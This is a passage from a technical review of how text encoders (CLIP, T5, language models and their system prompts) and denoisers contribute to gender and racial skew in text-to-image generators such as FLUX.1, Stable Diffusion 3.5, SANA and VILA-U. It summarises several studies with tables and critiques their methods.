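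Using the same guidance scale for both generators only partly solves the problem, because they may draw different people for an empty prompt. Researchers should therefore start with a scale of 1 and many sampling steps, then increase the scale and see how the gap changes. If two encoders give the same mix of people at a scale of 1 but different mixes at 7.5, their difference reaches the pictures through guidance. Unguided pictures are usually worse, however, which makes the people in them harder to label.

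Results from small models without text are a poor guide to the size of these effects in Stable Diffusion. An unconditional face generator learns one overall mix of people from thousands of faces. Stable Diffusion has to learn a separate mix for each occupation, sometimes from few pictures, and to distinguish prompts with similar embeddings. It's also unclear whether a bigger denoiser would shift less, since Zhang and colleagues' larger model did but Hakemi and colleagues' deeper ones shifted more.

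But the small models show that a denoiser can amplify a skew without a text encoder. The face generators trained on whole collections added roughly 1 to 13 points to the majority's share, with no text encoder or guidance. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, about 4 points of amplification remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched training captions to prompts. Those 4 points could therefore have arisen without any contribution from CLIP, but they could also be the net result of the encoder amplifying the skew by more than 4 points and the denoiser partly reducing it.

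## Generators with T5 or a language model as text encoder

Many recent text-to-image systems use another text encoder instead of CLIP or alongside it, and their images are heavily skewed too. These systems are a closer comparison than a face generator that takes no text, which can't show what happens to the word "nurse".

### CLIP and T5 side by side in FLUX.1

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024 without documenting its architecture, so Greenberg (2025) reconstructed it from the source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. FLUX.1 passes each prompt through two pretrained text encoders. T5, a language model from Google, returns a vector for each token, up to 512 tokens. CLIP returns a single vector that summarises the whole prompt.

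In the denoiser, T5's vectors are the text tokens that share the transformer's attention layers with the image tokens. CLIP's vector instead passes through a linear layer that expands it to 3,072 numbers, and the denoiser adds the result to similar vectors for the current denoising step and the guidance scale. The sum influences all parts of the image at once.

Most of the gender probes discussed earlier measured CLIP's summary vector, which is only one of the many vectors that Stable Diffusion 1 gives its denoiser. A gender lean in that vector is more directly relevant to FLUX.1, because its denoiser receives nothing else from CLIP. But FLUX.1's denoiser also receives T5's encoding of the word "nurse".

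Unlike CLIP, T5 was trained only on text, from which it could have learned that "nurse" often goes with "she". Black Forest Labs has not disclosed which images it used to train FLUX.1's denoiser, so outside researchers cannot compare the model's output with its training data the way Seshadri and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion.

### Changing only CLIP's vector

How much of a person's appearance can CLIP's summary vector control by itself? Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, tested this in FLUX.1-dev, the openly available version of the model, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also combines CLIP with T5. They took prompts $y_k$ for ten occupations, added an attribute $A$ such as "female" to each, and averaged the change in CLIP's vector:

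$$v_A=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big[E(y_k\oplus A)-E(y_k)\big].$$

The vector $v_A$ is scaled to length 1. During generation, the program picks an attribute at random and adds $\alpha v_A$ to the CLIP vector of a neutral prompt, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. T5 still receives the neutral prompt. If the added vector always determined the person's gender, the images would be split about evenly by gender.

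The test used four occupations, with 100 portraits each and a strength of 1.25. (The paper calls all four unseen, but mechanics were also among the ten occupations behind $v_A$.) The paper reports entropies, which the table converts into the approximate share of the less common gender:

| Occupation | FLUX.1, default | FLUX.1, shifted | SD 3.5 Large, default | SD 3.5 Large, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
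| firefighter | 11% | 48% | 1% | 44% |
| mechanic | 1% | 48% | 0% | 44% |
| flight attendant | 8% | 44% | 0% | 8% |
| nurse | 0% | 37% | 0% | 25% |

The denoiser can take a person's gender from CLIP's vector even when T5's input doesn't mention gender. Sambandham and Schön explain this by assuming, without testing it, that T5 handles the fine structure of the wording and CLIP handles broad attributes, including demographic ones. They never shifted T5's vectors, which might control gender just as well.

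The results for flight attendants in Stable Diffusion 3.5 fit the explanation poorly. If half the draws were shifted toward male, only about one in six of those produced a man. The rest still produced women, perhaps because of input from T5, the denoiser's default, or a shift that was too weak.

The strength needed to change the majority gender also varied. In FLUX.1, carpenters became mostly female at a strength of about 0.75, but nurses became mostly male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures stopped looking like the occupation. These thresholds measure how strongly the whole system defaults to one gender, not how much of that default comes from CLIP. As with the retrained encoders, a shift in CLIP's vector can cancel a skew that arose elsewhere.

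### Scenes with several people

A follow-up, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026), gives better evidence about where the default comes from, although it is mainly about bias in images of several people. CLIP's vector acts on the whole image, so shifting it pushes everyone in a group the same way. A set of such images can be balanced overall even if each image shows only one demographic group, for example only Black women in one image.

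Their method therefore gives each person a separate shift:

1. At step 4 of 21 in FLUX.1, a small network uses the denoiser's attention maps to find the people and draws a mask $M_i$ around each.
2. The program picks a race and a gender at random for every person.
3. For each person $i$, it runs the denoiser again with CLIP's vector shifted accordingly, which gives a new estimate $\hat v_i$ next to the ordinary one, $\hat v$.
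4. It combines them as $\hat v+\lambda\sum_i(\hat v_i-\hat v)\odot M_i$, so each shift applies only inside that person's mask. It repeats the last two steps until step 10.

Sambandham and Schön tested this on 30 occupations, with two to four people per image and 4,500 images for each method and generator. They measured diversity within an image as entropy over eight combinations of race and gender, from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1. They measured overall balance as the largest deviation from equal shares, which is converted in the table to the share of the largest racial group. A small deviation could also come from an underrepresented group, so some of the converted figures are upper limits.

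| Change to CLIP's vector | Diversity within images, FLUX.1 | Largest racial group, FLUX.1 | Diversity within images, SD 3.5 Large | Largest racial group, SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 81% | 0.55 | 71% |
| One shift per image | 0.29 | at most 31% | 0.32 | at most 30% |
| Demographic directions removed | 0.53 | 81% | 0.54 | 54% |
| One shift per person | 0.79 | at most 47% | 0.83 | at most 48% |

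The third row is the most relevant to the source of the bias. It uses FairImagen, an earlier method that projects CLIP's vector to remove the directions that separate demographic groups and leaves T5's vectors unchanged. In FLUX.1 this changed almost nothing, although adding a racial direction to the same vector completely changed the racial mix. So the denoiser responds to a racial direction in CLIP's vector, but its usual preference for one group doesn't seem to depend on bias already in that vector. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, FairImagen lowered the largest group's share by 17 points, so bias in CLIP's vector may matter more there.

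There are two reasons for caution. FairImagen was designed for U-Nets, and Sambandham and Schön had to rebuild it for these transformers, so a faulty adaptation could explain the lack of effect in FLUX.1. The projection also removes only linear differences between groups. The overall figures are less informative for gender because half the occupations were chosen as mostly male and half as mostly female, so opposite skews partly cancel out.

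By default, about 99% of FLUX.1's images of CEOs showed one gender. Shifting CLIP's summary vector separately for each person left that figure at 99%, even though about half of the CEOs should have received a female direction. The same shifts cut the largest racial group's share of CEOs from 93% to at most 47%, and cashiers went from 72% one gender to 52%. For CEOs, then, something other than CLIP's summary vector determined gender, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CLIP handles demographics and T5 handles the wording.

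CLIP's vector also controls more than demographics. With one shift per image, FLUX.1's average CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.321 to 0.236. Human raters also strongly preferred the version with separate shifts when asked which image fitted the caption better.

### Giving CLIP and T5 different prompts

A direct test of the division of labour would give the two encoders different prompts. They run separately, so this needs no training. For nurses, the four combinations would be:

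| CLIP receives | T5 receives | What the share of women measures |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a nurse | a photo of a nurse | The usual default |
| a photo of a person | a photo of a nurse | The default without "nurse" in CLIP's vector |
| a photo of a nurse | a photo of a person | The default without "nurse" in T5's vectors |
| a photo of a person | a photo of a person | The default for people in general |

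If the second row produced as many women as the first, FLUX.1 would not need CLIP's vector to produce the stereotype. A separate test could give CLIP "a male nurse" and T5 "a female nurse" to show which encoder has more influence on gender when they conflict. But that encoder may not have more influence on the default gender, when the prompt doesn't state one. Neither question can be answered from Chen and colleagues' tracing of FLUX.1, because they changed the gender word for both encoders at once.

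Mismatched prompts may produce odd pictures, because the denoiser was trained with the same caption going to both encoders. And if the skew followed the CLIP prompt, this would show that CLIP's vector carries the skew, but not where it originated. During training, both encoders received "nurse" with the same pictures, so the denoiser could have linked a surplus of women in those pictures to either encoder's output.

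### Language models and their system prompts

Other recent generators have no CLIP text encoder. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied four that instead use a language model or a vision-language model, which can also process images. These systems combine the user's prompt with a fixed instruction called the system prompt.

| Generator | Text encoder | Gist of the default system prompt |
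|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma-2 | Write an enhanced prompt with specific colours, shapes and textures, as in two examples |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Describe the colour, shape, size and arrangement of the objects and background |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small | Reason about image descriptions, with a focus on objects and actions, and don't speculate |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Generate high-quality images that follow the user's instructions |

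Gemma-2 is a language model trained on text, while Qwen2.5-VL was also trained on images. Neither has to generate text for the image generator to use. In SANA, for example, Gemma-2 processes the instruction and the user's prompt together, and the denoiser receives the resulting vectors. In Gemma-2, as in CLIP's text encoder, information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so an instruction placed before "a botanist" can change the vectors for "botanist". None of the four instructions asks for a particular gender or race.

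Park and colleagues compared these generators with four that use CLIP and T5. Their 1,024 prompts cover 256 occupations at four levels: the occupation alone, the occupation with an attribute such as "Asian", the occupation with an attribute and an activity, and a long description written by a language model. Each generator produced ten images per prompt, and a vision-language model classified the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in them, except for any attribute stated in the prompt.

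The bias score is the distance between the observed shares and equal shares, scaled so that 1 means everyone is in one group. The study has three gender categories, and if all three count towards the equal shares, a generator that draws half men and half women scores 0.5 rather than 0. With ten images per prompt, chance would raise that generator's average score to about 0.56.

Even so, the scores are very high. For gender, Qwen-Image scored 0.925 and SANA 0.906, which correspond to roughly 95% and 94% of one gender for a typical prompt. So a generator can produce severe gender skews without CLIP as its text encoder. CLIP may still cause bias in Stable Diffusion 1, because two different causes can each be enough to produce the same stereotype. CLIP may also have influenced the generators that don't use it as a text encoder, for example if it was used to select their training pictures.

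### Eight generators compared

On average, the generators with a language model scored higher than those with CLIP and T5, and Park and colleagues regard the language models as a pathway for bias. The ranking depends on which model judges the images, however. These are the average scores with two alternative judges, for the six generators that both of them covered:

| Generator | Text encoder | Judge: InternVL3 | Judge: GPT-4o |
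|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| SD 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma-2 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 |

According to GPT-4o, FLUX.1 Kontext is more biased than SANA, and the two FLUX.1 models differ by 0.080. This is more than the 0.066 difference between the averages of the two families, which shows that bias can vary substantially between models with the same type of text encoder.

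The eight generators also differ in size, denoiser and training images. Separating these influences would require changing only the text encoder, so the comparison is weak evidence that language models make generators more biased. It is also weak evidence that CLIP is the main cause of bias, since the generators without CLIP were at least as skewed.

The scores for the long descriptions partly measure the stereotypes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model that expanded the prompts. It often added a gender, giving the cab driver "his weathered face" and making the home health aide a professional woman in her late forties. All ten images of the cab driver come from that one description, so a generator that follows it perfectly gets a very high bias score. Prompt expansion can thus create a stereotype before any text encoder processes the prompt.

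### Removing the system prompt

Testing within one generator avoids most of these problems because the weights stay the same. Park and colleagues removed the default system prompt from Qwen-Image and SANA. They also tested their own remedy, FairPro, which has the language model identify stereotypes that each prompt might invite and then write a new system prompt.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image, gender | Qwen-Image, all attributes | SANA, gender | SANA, all attributes |
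|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.876 |
| None | 0.917 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.867 |
| FairPro | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.771 | 0.790 |

Removing the default prompt had little effect. For gender, the change in Qwen-Image corresponds to about half a percentage point, and SANA became slightly more skewed. With InternVL3 as judge, SANA's gender score went down slightly instead, so the direction of its change is uncertain. Almost all the skew in these images must come from something other than the default prompt.

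The text embeddings changed more than the images did. Park and colleagues measured the gender lean of occupation embeddings by comparing them with words such as "he" and "she". With the system prompt, the average similarity was 0.712 to the male words and 0.682 to the female ones. Without it, the figures were 0.705 and 0.692, so the gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.013. Because the gap more than halved while the images stayed nearly as skewed, this result is poor evidence that the lean in the embeddings causes the skew in the images. The comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.x showed the same pattern.

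Park and colleagues also had the language model write out text from its internal representation of neutral prompts. The demographics in this text matched those in the images 64% of the time, but that figure means little without a base rate. If 77% of the texts and 77% of the images depicted men, they would agree on gender about 65% of the time even if the two were unrelated. A better measure would correct for chance or check whether the occupations with the highest share of men in the texts also have the highest share in the images. The denoiser also doesn't necessarily receive this text, and Park and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic probe.

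FairPro's success shows that a system prompt can influence who appears in the picture, but it doesn't show that the default system prompt caused the bias. Using the same general instruction to be fair for every prompt actually raised the score for prompts that named only an occupation, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA.

The denoisers were probably trained with the default instruction, so removing it gives them slightly unfamiliar vectors. The removal test shows what the instruction contributes to the finished system, but a generator trained without one might behave differently.

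### Image tokens in unified multimodal models

In some generators, a language model produces the image itself. These unified multimodal models use an image tokenizer to convert images into sequences of discrete tokens. The language model learns to continue a prompt with image tokens, much as it would with words, and the tokenizer's decoder turns those tokens into an image.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, measured the gap between the shares of men and women in images generated by six unified multimodal language models, with 160 images for each of 50 occupations. The gaps ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. They then examined whether the bias in one of the models, VILA-U, came from the tokenizer or the language model.

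To test the tokenizer, the researchers used it to encode a balanced set of face photographs. A simple classifier trained on the resulting embeddings predicted gender accurately. Prompts naming a group also nearly always produced images of that group. The researchers concluded that the tokenizer was an unlikely source of the bias.

For the language model, they compared the image tokens for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those for "a photo of a male firefighter" and "a photo of a female firefighter". The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

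$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, in bits, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The neutral prompt's tokens were closest to the tokens for the gender that dominated its images. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

But skewed images make this result almost inevitable. Suppose 90% of the neutral images show men, the tokens for men and women never overlap, and the neutral prompt's tokens are a mix of the two. Their divergence is then 0.05 bits from the male prompt's tokens and 0.76 bits from the female prompt's, regardless of where the model learned its preference. The test can rule out only the possibility that the language model produced a balanced mix of tokens and the decoder turned women into men, because the neutral tokens would then have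 been about equally far from both prompts.

The comparison between VILA-U's language model and its decoder isn't fair, because the language model both processes the prompt and determines the content of the image, while the decoder never receives the prompt. The language model therefore combines the roles of the text encoder and the denoiser in Stable Diffusion. Locating the bias there is like saying that Stable Diffusion's bias arises somewhere before the autoencoder, which leaves open whether it comes from the text encoder or the denoiser.

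The tokenizer's test is also too easy to pass, because a classifier can separate men from women in the embeddings even if the tokenizer distorts one group more than the other. A more informative test would encode and decode photographs of equal numbers of men and women, then count how many of each appear in the output. Any difference would come from the tokenizer, and it could also have affected the language model, which was trained on tokenized images.

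In the same study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned VILA-U on a balanced set of synthetic pictures in two ways. Training it to produce text from the pictures lowered the gender gap in its images only from 0.89 to 0.83, while training it to produce the pictures from text lowered the gap to 0.27. Another model, Janus, often declined to state a gender when asked about an occupation, yet the gap in its images was 0.87. A model's text about an occupation can therefore be a poor predictor of gender bias in its images, even when the same network produces both.
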